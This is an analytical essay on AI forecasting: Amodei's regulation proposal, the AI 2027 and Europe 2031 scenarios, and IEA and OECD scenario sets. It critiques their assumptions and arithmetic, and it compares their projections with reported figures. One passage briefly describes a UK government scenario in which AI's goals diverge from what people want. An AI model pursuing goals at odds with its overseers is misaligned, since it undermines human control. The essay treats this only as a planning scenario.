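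In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law covering the most advanced developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

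Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often at the expense of new competitors. If the proposed rules cost each developer $50 million a year, that would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. Amodei's plan is aimed at the most advanced developers, so it would not affect most start-ups at first. They would face the costs as they caught up and began to threaten Anthropic.

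The waiting period could help or hurt Anthropic. If every developer has to wait, the leader keeps its lead. If foreign rivals don't have to, a company that is three months ahead could lose most of its advantage during a 90-day wait.

A leader who sincerely fears AI should support rules that burden their own company more than its rivals, and keep supporting them after falling behind. One who wants protection from competitors should prefer rules that large companies can easily afford, and resist any that limit their own company's sales. Amodei's opposition to a general pause fits a desire for protection, but also a sincere belief that a pause wouldn't work. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish supported a lower compute threshold although he expected it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which fits sincere fear better. The backing from Altman, Hassabis and Musk is weak evidence either way,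 because all three could be afraid and could also gain.

Warnings may also work as advertising, since a product that could threaten civilisation must be powerful. If so, a company's warnings should get stronger when it needs money. Amodei's November plan came out in the month that Anthropic sold its shares, but his January essay had made a similar case long before the sale.

The combination of early dates and warnings is easier to explain by who chooses to work on AI than by a wish to sell it. Three-quarters of the contest entrants that Epoch AI describes gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Most of them were junior professionals who stood to gain little from rules that protect Anthropic. If people who expect powerful and dangerous AI are more likely to work on it, some of them will end up running AI companies and saying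 in public what they believed before they had anything to sell. This makes it more plausible that Amodei is sincere, without making his date more likely to be right.

Amodei's forecast can be checked at the end of 2027. If AI can do Nobel-level work in many fields by then, he will have known something the expert panel didn't, or guessed better. If it can't, that won't show whether he believed the forecast or was promoting his company, since he would have named the same year either way. Continued support for a law that had begun to reduce Anthropic's sales would be better evidence of sincerity.

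## Two narrative scenarios, AI 2027 and Europe 2031

Governments can't do much with a date for AGI unless they also have some idea of what would happen on the way. Two widely read stories offer one. *AI 2027* (April 2025) follows an American company whose AI takes over the company's research and becomes superintelligent, far better than people at almost everything, by the end of 2027. *Europe 2031* (June 2026) follows the European Union as it falls behind in AI and loses control of its own future. The people behind both want governments to act. Like the Citrini memo, each story is persuasive mainly because it describes one chain of events in detail. *Europe 2031* also takes its forecast of the world's AI computing power largely from *AI 2027*.

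### From chip factories to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built AI 2027 on several separate forecasts, which are set out on its *Research* page. Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast, started with chip production. He expected the supply of AI chips to be limited by fast memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor. Manufacturers would double their capacity for both each year, but output would grow only about 1.65-fold because each new generation is harder to make, which reduces output by a factor of about 1.2. Chips would also become 1.35 times more efficient each year. Together, these rates would increase compute about 2.25-fold a year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

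Dean expected the leading company's share of this total to reach 15% to 20%. In the story, that company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, a date taken from a separate timeline model. It spends 6% of its compute on running about 300,000 copies of its AI as researchers, and by the end of the year another 35% on their experiments. Research goes four times as fast as before in early 2027 and 2,000 times as fast by the end of the year.

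Dean called his forecasts of chip supply and ownership informed and largely independent of the story, but described his forecast of how the company would use its compute internally as a best guess. The chip forecast could therefore turn out right even if AI never took over AI research.

### The curve behind the date

The timeline model extrapolated METR's measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, to the point where AI could do all of an AI company's coding. The main technical criticism concerned how much weight the model gave to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of task length takes less time than the one before.

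To see why this matters, suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today, the next doubling takes six months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time. The time needed for n doublings is then

T = 6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

which never reaches 60 months, however large n gets.

| Task length required | Doublings | If every doubling takes six months | If each takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
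| 128 hours, about three weeks of work | 7 | 42 months | 31 months |
| 2,048 hours, about a year of work | 11 | 66 months | 41 months |
| 262,144 hours, about 130 years of work | 18 | 108 months | 51 months |

Evidence about how good AI is today also barely affects the date. If today's AI could only manage tasks of three and a half seconds, it would need ten extra doublings to reach a year of work. That would add five years on the steady path but only one on the accelerating path, so the date depends mostly on the assumed curve. There is a case for some acceleration, since an AI that can do a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year project, but nobody knows how much.

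The AI Futures Project has since conceded much of this. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, lists "huge weaknesses" in using task length: it is unclear what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend accelerates. The original model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the story, had a median of 2030 at the time because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

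The project now prefers to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI could replace the engineers, and u − 1 doubles every d months, then

months remaining = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give about 21 months and a date of May 2028. The date would be September 2027 with u = 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and April 2030 with u = 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

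This is an improvement, because researchers can in principle measure today's uplift. But some of the evidence comes from an interested party, Anthropic, whose employees reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The update accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that a constant exaggeration wouldn't explain the rapid growth.

Kokotajlo was struck that task length, uplift and company revenue all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he guessed the parameters for all three. According to the update, its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

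The August update also changed the forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by new laws wouldn't make them wrong. This makes them more useful to someone deciding whether to pass such a law, but less useful for predicting what will happen.

### The most likely year and the median

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) calls its story both a "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". Many readers took the year in the title as a prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians had been somewhat later.

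The most likely year for AGI to arrive can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AGI arrives before 2027, 20% that it arrives in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and less than 10% in any later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives in some other year or never, and the chance that it has arrived doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029.

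The later forecasts are for an "automated coder", which is slightly less capable than the superhuman coder. An AI company that had one would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median forecasts as of early 2026.

| When | Forecast | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in the story | March 2027 |
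| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, timeline model | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, Lifland's median | 2030 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Slightly earlier than in April |

The forecasts have moved both earlier and later, as one would expect from people who respond to evidence. If anything, the interest shows in the presentation. AI 2027 builds its story around the most likely year, which is earlier than the date by which at least one author thought the odds were even, and far more people saw the title than read the supplements.

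According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, founded an organisation that campaigns for AI safety. The project's chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, helps to manage an AI venture fund. Fast AI progress makes a safety campaign more urgent and an AI investment more valuable, so the two interests don't offset each other.

### Two endings and a later plan

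AI 2027 has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that neither was a recommendation and that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They finished the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and then added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome. The slowdown is therefore partly a normative scenario, one built around a desirable outcome. Both endings start from roughly the same premises, so neither explores what would happen if AI progress stalled.

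The project put its recommendations in a separate scenario, *AI 2040*, in summer 2026. Kommersant's *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ* describes the scenario's "Plan A", an international deal to pause the training of the most powerful models and open AI research to inspection by other countries. The plan would also adapt data centres and chip factories so that they could be shut down quickly if a country broke the deal. Publishing the plan separately makes it easier for readers to reject it without rejecting the earlier forecast.

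AI 2027 is also open about the limits of its confidence. Its role-playing exercises start in April 2027 of the story because it considers that the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Superintelligence, the part that made the story famous, comes after that point.

### How the story compares with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, so two years of the story would take about three years. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% or 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the less flattering figure first. The August update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the method. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

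The update judged the early 2026 chapter, which is about the automation of coding, very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter less so. In the latter, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring compute, and the leading American company becomes secure against criminal hackers. The update found no sign of the merger and judged that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of that security standard.

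Dean's economic and technical numbers can also be checked. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* includes OpenAI's own forecast for its 2027 capacity, which is close to Dean's.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | What is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power for AI worldwide, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW at full load |
| Spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | About $755 billion by five cloud companies, some of it not for AI |
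| Leading company's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13.1 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $33 billion at Anthropic in nine months |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | About 10 GW | OpenAI forecasts "low double-digit" GW |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest known |

Dean's revenue forecast was close, but his forecasts for power and spending were too low, although differences in measurement may explain part of the power gap. He seems to have greatly overestimated the size of training runs. His figure is eight times the largest known run and at least 40 times the runs for most Claude models released in 2026. Unless companies have kept larger runs secret, AI has improved at close to the pace the story predicted with far smaller training runs than Dean expected, so the reasoning behind that prediction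 was partly wrong.

### Who wrote Europe 2031

Europe 2031 is an 18,000-word story about a European Commission official who can't persuade her superiors to take AI seriously. In the plot outlined in Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), the United States rations access to advanced AI by country in 2029 and halves most of Europe's allocation. In 2031 it demands control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Europe 2031 then makes five recommendations, the first of which is huge investment in European data centres in partnership with American companies.

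Europe 2031's *About* (2026) page names seven authors. Daan Juijn and Alex Petropoulos work at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that wants Europe to prepare for advanced AI. Philip Fox works at the KIRA Center, an AI think tank in Berlin. Stan van Baarsen works at the Delta Institute, and Lily Stelling is affiliated with an AI governance group at Oxford. Judith Dada is a general partner at the venture capital fund Visionaries Club and advises the German government. Michiel Bakker is an assistant professor at MIT and a researcher at Google DeepMind.

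They wrote in a personal capacity, mostly in their free time, and took no money from the AI industry. Still, Google is one of the few companies that could build the data centres they recommend, and public support for robotics and industrial AI could help a European venture fund. There is no evidence that either interest affected the story.

A selection effect is easier to show. In *Europe 2031*, a post in her newsletter dadalogue, Dada recalls that the others found her through her posts about AI on X, and that after a few meetings they found they saw the world in much the same way. A Shell-style exercise would have brought in someone with a different view.

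### From 435 GW to 370 GW

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) starts from a 2025 AI Futures Project estimate that the world's AI capacity would reach 435 GW by 2030. Juijn and colleagues thought this was too high because chip factories couldn't expand quickly enough. They expected annual growth to slow from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, when capacity would be about 370 GW.

The cut was larger than these two totals suggest, because they are for different years. An earlier draft of the forecast used an updated AI Futures Project estimate of 300 GW for 2030 and fitted an S-shaped curve to get 373 GW in 2031. The estimate for 2030 therefore fell from 435 GW to 300 GW, or by 31%.

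Dean's original text already implied less than 435 GW in 2030. He expected growth in chip production to slow to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If yearly additions had grown at that rate from the 33 GW he forecast for 2027, the world would have had about 219 GW in 2030, about half as much. Reaching 435 GW must therefore require a later slowdown or chips that use more power.

The table reconstructs the path to 2031, starting from Epoch AI's 30 GW. Each year's growth rate is 23% smaller than the last, so growth falls from 120% in 2025 to 25% in 2031.

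| Year | Growth during the year | Capacity at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 2.2 times | 30 GW |
| 2026 | 1.92 times | 58 GW |
| 2027 | 1.71 times | 99 GW |
| 2028 | 1.55 times | 153 GW |
| 2029 | 1.42 times | 217 GW |
| 2030 | 1.32 times | 288 GW |
| 2031 | 1.25 times | 360 GW |

This ends within 4% of the published 373 GW. With the same two growth rates, capacity would reach about 550 GW if the growth factor instead fell by an equal amount each year, so the timing of the slowdown changes the total by nearly 200 GW.

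Juijn and colleagues checked their total against the supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. They assumed about 700 machines by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI, AI would have 390 to 430 GW, a little more than they forecast.

Replacing worn-out chips narrows the margin. If AI chips last four years, as McKinsey assumed, all those installed by the end of 2027 will have worn out by the end of 2031. On the path in the table, factories would have to supply about 430 GW in total, including 360 GW still running and 69 GW already worn out. The forecast still passes, but only just. The check covers only supply and doesn't test whether anyone would pay for the chips.

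### The same world in both versions

Europe 2031 ends badly, but an epilogue hints at a future in which Europe changed course in time. The compute forecast covers both outcomes.

| | Default story | Hopeful epilogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World AI capacity, 2031 | 373 GW | 373 GW |
| Europe's share | Just over 5% | 15% |
| Europe's capacity | 21 GW | 56 GW |

Juijn and colleagues keep the total fixed because chip factories already run close to their limit, so a data centre in Europe gets chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, mostly to the United States. This assumption is reasonable while demand exceeds supply, but it means that neither version tests what would happen if customers didn't want every available chip.

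If AI disappointed and world capacity grew only 1.25-fold a year from 30 GW, capacity would reach 114 GW in 2031. A 15% share would be 17 GW, less than Europe has in the bad version of the Europe 2031 scenario. If Europe had built 56 GW anyway, it would have about half of the world's AI capacity. It would also no longer face the danger in the scenario, where America rations computing because of a shortage. In a glut, American cloud companies would be competing for European customers.

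*Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes one in which AI fails to transform the economy as promised and private investors stop funding huge new data centres.

Even the 21 GW is uncertain, because it assumes that most announced projects get built. AI World, which tracks European projects, warns that the ten largest make up more than half of planned capacity and that its forecast may count one Dutch project twice. Europe's total rose from 17.5 GW in the draft to almost 21 GW in the published version, and roughly all of the increase came from a larger figure for France.

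### The cost of acting on the wrong story

Frederike Kaltheuner shares the sense of urgency in Europe 2031 but published a long criticism of its plan. She argues that a 15% share, though it sounds modest, would mean 55 GW on European soil, up from about 2 GW today. Running 55 GW continuously would use about 480 TWh a year, more than Germany's total electricity consumption in 2024, though real consumption would be somewhat lower. The scenario's default story already includes 21 GW, but the extra 35 GW would cost about $1.6 trillion at the $47 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's letters of intent implied.

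Her main objection is that one can go wrong by ignoring a real danger or by committing to a false one, and that the story dramatises only the first mistake. Let p be the probability that the world turns out as the story describes, B what Europe would gain in that world by having built, and C what it would lose by having built in any other. Building is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Europe 2031 describes B in vivid detail but gives neither p nor C. Kaltheuner counts wasted billions, weakened democratic norms and deeper dependence on three American cloud companies as part of C. She also sketches futures in which the plan would be a mistake: AI investment could collapse, competing models could become interchangeable and cheap, or freely available models could stay good enough for most uses. Europe 2031 rules out the last by having both Washington and Beijing ban such models.

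Other critics criticize the format. Von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, objects that the fiction hides the analysis and assumptions behind it. *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* also says that the assumptions stay implicit in the narrative. This objection applies less to the compute forecast than to the economics. The compute forecast comes with its sources and a spreadsheet, but the claim that countries without the best models would be ruined has no comparable support.

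The authors reply that the story is "not meant to be a prediction" and only has to be plausible enough to take seriously. Its central danger soon looked more plausible. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, reports that two days after publication the US government told Anthropic to block foreigners from its latest model, which the story had expected in 2029. But spending on the scale the authors recommend still requires some view of how likely that danger is.

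They also stress that their compute forecast "does not presuppose" AI 2027's other predictions about AI progress. This is broadly correct. Dean derived his numbers from packaging, memory and wafers, so readers who find superintelligence in 2027 absurd can still accept them. But the forecast does depend on AI companies finding customers, because Dean expected companies with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars to pay for the growth. So far, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than he expected.

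Europe 2031 argues that Europeans should scrutinise AI companies' predictions for conflicts of interest but not dismiss them: "Just because AI companies say it's sunny doesn't mean it's dark outside." It adds that Silicon Valley's predictions have held up far better than those of European sceptics. That is fair for spending and revenue, where even forecasters with a stake in AI often guessed too low, but less fair for the dates that Musk, Altman and Amodei gave for 2025.

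Juijn told Science|Business, in *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction on AI*, that he would prefer European-owned data centres running on sustainable power, but no longer thinks this is realistic. Kaltheuner doubts that American guarantees of access would hold, because in the scenario Washington cuts Europe's allocation as soon as computing runs short. Juijn answers, in Schaefer's article, that in the worst case Europe could cut the electricity to American-owned data centres on its soil. That threat would work if American companies badly needed the capacity for customers elsewhere. If the data centres mostly served European businesses, or if there were spare computing capacity, Europe would mainly be cutting off its own supply.

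## Official scenario sets from the IEA and the OECD

AI 2027 and Europe 2031 each follow a single chain of events most of the way. Two organisations in Paris that answer to governments publish sets of scenarios instead. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its member countries on energy, has four scenarios for data centres' future electricity use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 industrialised countries, has four for AI itself. Neither organisation sells chips or electricity, so their sets should be a fairer test of the scenario method than any company's. But their member governments have strong preferences about energy, and someone still has to choose which scenarios to include.

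### Four cases for data-centre electricity

The IEA published its cases for data centre electricity use in *Energy and AI* in April 2025. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. In the Base Case, they use about 945 TWh in 2030, and the IEA projects about 1,200 TWh for 2035. Three "sensitivity cases" change some of the assumptions.

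| Case | How it differs from the Base Case | 2035 | Average growth per year from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster, and supply chains and sites cause fewer delays | Over 1,700 TWh | 14% |
| Base | | About 1,200 TWh | 10% |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI and other services takes less electricity | About 970 TWh | 8% |
| Headwinds | People adopt AI more slowly, and bottlenecks delay construction | About 700 TWh | 5% |

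The IEA's text gives a 2030 total only for the Base Case. Consumption in Headwinds levels off at around 700 TWh, so it is presumably near that figure by 2030.

In all four of the IEA's cases, growth in data centres' electricity use slows after 2030, although the results for 2035 range from 42% below the Base Case to 45% above it. In the Base Case, growth drops from about 15% a year to about 5%. If it stayed at 15%, data centres would use about 1,900 TWh in 2035, more than in the Lift-Off case. The IEA relied mainly on the industry's own projections of server shipments, which cover only the next few years, so it had to choose the later growth rates itself.

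Other forecasters go well beyond the top of this range. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the IEA's latest outlook, puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 GW now, with another 120 GW to come by 2030. That would make 240 GW, close to McKinsey's middle scenario and Roland Berger's forecast. If data centres drew a little under half of that on average, they would use 1,000 TWh a year. At the same rate of use, the 373 GW of AI capacity in Europe 2031 would take about 1,550 TWh a year. Adding ordinary data centres would push the total for 2031 past Lift-Off's figure for 2035. The IEA may be right to think this too high, but none of its four cases shows grid planners what would happen if demand grew that fast.

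The IEA also changed adoption and supply together. A team using the two-by-two grid would have crossed them:

| | Supply chains loosen | Supply chains stay tight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People adopt AI quickly | Lift-Off | No case |
| People adopt AI slowly | No case | Headwinds |

Slow adoption with plenty of supply produces a glut, which ruined the telecoms companies and is the outcome Georgia's electricity customers have most reason to fear. Fast adoption with tight supply is close to what happened next. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that the major AI providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year, while memory chips, grid connections and gas turbines became harder to get.

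The High Efficiency scenario has a different problem, which is that demand is hard to hold fixed while efficiency changes, even in a thought experiment. The IEA assumed that better hardware and software would save more than 15% of electricity while demand for services stayed the same. In its 2026 update, it found that the energy needed for each AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If energy use for a typical task fell tenfold over that year, these data centres did about 15 times as much work in 2025. People use AI for different things as it gets cheaper, and some newer uses, such as video generation and agents, take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

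### Whether demand has stayed in range

Data centre electricity use has so far stayed close to the IEA's Base Case. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17%, which it described as in line with its projections. Steady growth along the Base Case would have given about 477 TWh.

One year of growth is weak evidence for choosing between the cases, however. If consumption in the Headwinds case reaches 700 TWh in 2030, it grows by about 9% a year from 2024. Actual growth in 2025 was well above that, but consumption could still be about 700 TWh in 2030 if growth fell to about 8% a year after 2025. The 485 TWh is also an estimate, because data-centre companies disclose so little about their electricity use. The IEA bases its estimates largely on server shipments, so comparing the estimate with the projection partly compares the IEA's model with itself.

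Satellite images give the agency a more independent check. It has used them to track 93 purpose-built AI data centres. Their capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), and would reach about 50 GW once the sites are complete. The images can confirm that the buildings and cooling equipment exist, but not how heavily the chips inside are used.

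The IEA's Base Case projection of data-centre electricity use in 2030 rose only 6% in 19 months, from 945 TWh in April 2025 to 950 TWh in April 2026 and 1,000 TWh in the *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. AMD, by contrast, nearly doubled one of its forecasts for 2030 in three months. The IEA says that shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment "moderate our outlook". Investment was higher than it had expected, but the shortages kept the extra money from speeding up data-centre construction. If that is right, the Base Case changed little because higher investment and tighter supply roughly cancelled out, which is more reassuring about the figure than about the assumptions behind it.

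The April update also moved the uncertainty to later years. The IEA wrote that bottlenecks made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in relieving them could lead to an even higher case after 2030, when growth slows sharply in the Base Case.

### How 945 TWh became a forecast

Several publications reported the IEA's figures without their conditions. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* says the IEA "forecasts" a 3% share of world electricity in 2030, and attributes that share to AI data centres alone, although it covers all data centres. The trade magazine OGN instead treated the middle of the range as its top, describing consumption as "potentially climbing as high as" 1,200 TWh in 2035. A year later, the headline of the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* presented another central projection as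 certain.

Reporting the set properly isn't hard. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a short news item, describes all four cases and gives the 2035 range of 700 to 1,700 TWh.

But the IEA is partly to blame. It named one case "Base" and the others "sensitivity cases", and it used the Base Case for its breakdowns by region and type of equipment, so a reader looking for a 2030 figure for China or Japan gets the Base Case figure. The agency also wrote that the United States "is set to" use more electricity for data centres by 2030 than for making all energy-intensive goods, which is how people describe something they expect. Spaniol and Rowland's definition requires a scenario to belong to a set of meaningful alternatives, and the IEA's cases are closer to one forecast with three tests of how far it might be wrong.

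In the November 2026 outlook, the central data-centre figure appears under a different name, the Stated Policies Scenario. This is one of a set of scenarios for the whole energy system, and governments have argued over that set much more than over data centres.

### The return of Current Policies

The IEA's net-zero pathway, introduced in 2021, is a normative scenario that starts from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. The Current Policies Scenario starts from the laws already in effect and projects what would happen if governments added no more. The IEA had published this scenario for years but stopped in 2020.

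In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said the United States would leave the IEA unless it reformed. American officials and Republicans in Congress had complained that the agency promoted the move away from fossil fuels instead of describing energy markets. That November, the IEA brought back its Current Policies scenario, in which oil and gas demand grows until 2050. Climate campaigners called the scenario unrealistic, the same criticism that supporters of fossil fuels had made of the net-zero pathway.

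Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, said the scenarios "illustrate the key decision points that lie ahead", as quoted in Down To Earth's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). This is a good reason to publish several scenarios in any year, but it doesn't explain why this one returned in 2025. One reasonable explanation is that the United States was repealing climate policies that year, which made planned policies a poorer guide to what governments would do and a scenario limited to existing law more useful. The timing is also consistent with American pressure. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require records of what agency staff discussed before July, or the scenario disappearing again after a change of American government.

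The 2026 outlook has both disputed scenarios. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) gives the main results:

| Scenario | Starting point | Electricity's share of final energy use, 2035 | Warming by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current Policies | Only policies in force by August 2026 | 28% | About 2.9°C |
| Stated Policies | Also allows for policies that governments have announced | 29% | About 2.5°C |
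| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | The goal | 35% | Below 1.5°C, after a peak of about 1.7°C |

Both sides were right that the other's scenario is improbable, but neither scenario was meant to be probable. Hardly anyone expects governments to pass no new energy laws for the rest of the century, and few expect them to do everything the net-zero pathway requires, which includes approving no new conventional oil and gas projects with long lead times. "Unrealistic" is a fair objection to a forecast, but it is a fair objection to either kind of scenario only if the critic can show that the events in it couldn't happen.

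The choice still matters because it changes how the other scenarios look. In a set with only Stated Policies and the net-zero pathway, Stated Policies is the hotter of the two, the future readers are supposed to avoid. Adding Current Policies puts the same 2.5°C in the middle of three, without anyone altering a number or mislabelling a scenario. An oil company can now accurately describe rising demand as one of the IEA's scenarios, and a campaigner can just as accurately cite the net-zero pathway against a new oil field.

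Readers also confuse these labels. According to the headline of Down To Earth's 2026 article, the outlook backs a goal of 35% electrification, which the hosts of that year's UN climate summit were promoting. But the IEA's 35% is what a net-zero world would need, so it isn't evidence that 35% is achievable. India hadn't endorsed the pledge and was arguing about fairness and finance, which the scenario doesn't resolve.

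### Four paths for AI

The OECD gives all its AI scenarios equal standing. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They drew on recent trends, the main uncertainties about what comes next, and consultations with experts. They also used the OECD's trial capability indicators, which compare AI with human abilities in areas such as language and problem solving. They aimed to give governments a common baseline for thinking about AI's effects.

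The OECD has asked normative questions about AI futures as well as exploratory ones. Its Expert Group on AI Futures began by describing desirable and undesirable futures, then looked for actions that might steer towards the first and away from the second, according to the minutes of a meeting (OECD, 2024). Keeping the normative and exploratory exercises separate makes it harder to mistake a desired future for a likely one.

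The stall path is the most valuable of the four, because neither McKinsey's scenarios nor the two endings of AI 2027 include that possibility. But the four OECD paths differ only in how fast AI progresses. They don't cover whether capable AI will be expensive or cheap, or whether one company or hundreds will control it, which a finance ministry would want to know at least as much as the pace.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is broader, rating five scenarios on six scales that include security, job displacement and international cooperation. In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, its goals diverge from what people want, and countries neglect safety as they race each other. Combining all this in one story makes it vivid, but readers can't separate the danger of very capable AI from the danger of a race.

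The UK government's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* states that scenarios "are not predictions". But the first key finding of the 2026 exercise, that "AI capabilities will continue to increase", is a forecast, and probably a correct one. The government could give it a probability if it came from research. If it came from comparing the five scenarios, though, it may only repeat an assumption their writers made in all of them.

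Progress during 2026 best fits the "continue" scenario, with some signs of "accelerate". METR's measure of task length, which had been doubling about every seven months, doubled with a single new model in the spring. That would be unexpected if progress had stalled or slowed. But one model could be an outlier, and it would take several to show a faster trend.

The paths are also hard to score at their 2030 deadline because their names describe the pace of progress, not the level of capability reached. If progress continued until 2028 and then stopped, AI would be far more capable than if it had stopped in February 2026, when the paper appeared, but both outcomes could be called a "stall". To settle which path came true, the OECD would have to specify in advance which scores on its indicators correspond to each.

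### A slump in the OECD's economic forecast

The OECD's economists have to publish one growth forecast, so they can't treat four paths equally. In the *Economic Outlook* of 4 December 2026, they forecast world economic growth of 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026). They raised the forecast partly because of the boom in AI investment.

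The main forecast comes with a downside scenario in which share prices slump, investors demand more compensation for risk and energy stays expensive. Global growth would be 2.6% in 2027, 0.7 percentage points below the main forecast, and 2.7% in 2028, 0.6 points below. After two years the world economy would be about 1.3% smaller than in the main forecast.

Common Dreams' *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'* (2026) reports that economists are worried about circular AI financing among a few large firms. They warn that if returns disappoint, the damage could spread to private lenders and banks. They also found that most adults in rich countries have tried AI, but fewer than 10% use it daily for work.

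But the 0.7 points combine the effects of an AI slump and an energy shock, which comes mainly from wars in the Middle East and Ukraine, and the published total doesn't separate the two. The size of the AI effect can be roughly estimated. The five largest cloud companies will spend about $755 billion in 2026, and the world economy produces about $120 trillion a year. If they halved their spending, that alone would remove about 0.3% of world output. Losses on shares and bad loans would add to this, as would lower spending by people who felt poorer.

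One reason to combine the shocks is that the risks could compound, as Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, said in The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026). Governments have already borrowed heavily to soften the energy shock, so they would have less room to respond to a crash. The combined figure is the right one for a finance minister checking whether the budget would survive, but without the separate runs it is almost useless to somebody deciding how much to worry about AI investment in particular.

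Scarpetta told *The Guardian* that the scenario was not a prediction for the next year, but news outlets still emphasised different parts of the report. Reuters led with the higher growth forecast, while Common Dreams, a progressive news site, led with a "significant risk" of an AI-fuelled crash. The OECD had estimated how large the crash would be but not how likely it was, so each outlet could choose which part to put first.

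### Whether to attach probabilities

The OECD gives no probabilities for its four AI paths, probably because the experts had little confidence in their ability to predict, as Pathak (2026) reports in *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030*. This isn't a very good reason, because an expert with no idea which path is most likely can give each one 25%. A minister would then know not to dismiss either the path where AI progress stalls or the one where it accelerates. Without any probabilities, the minister can plan for whichever path suits the budget.

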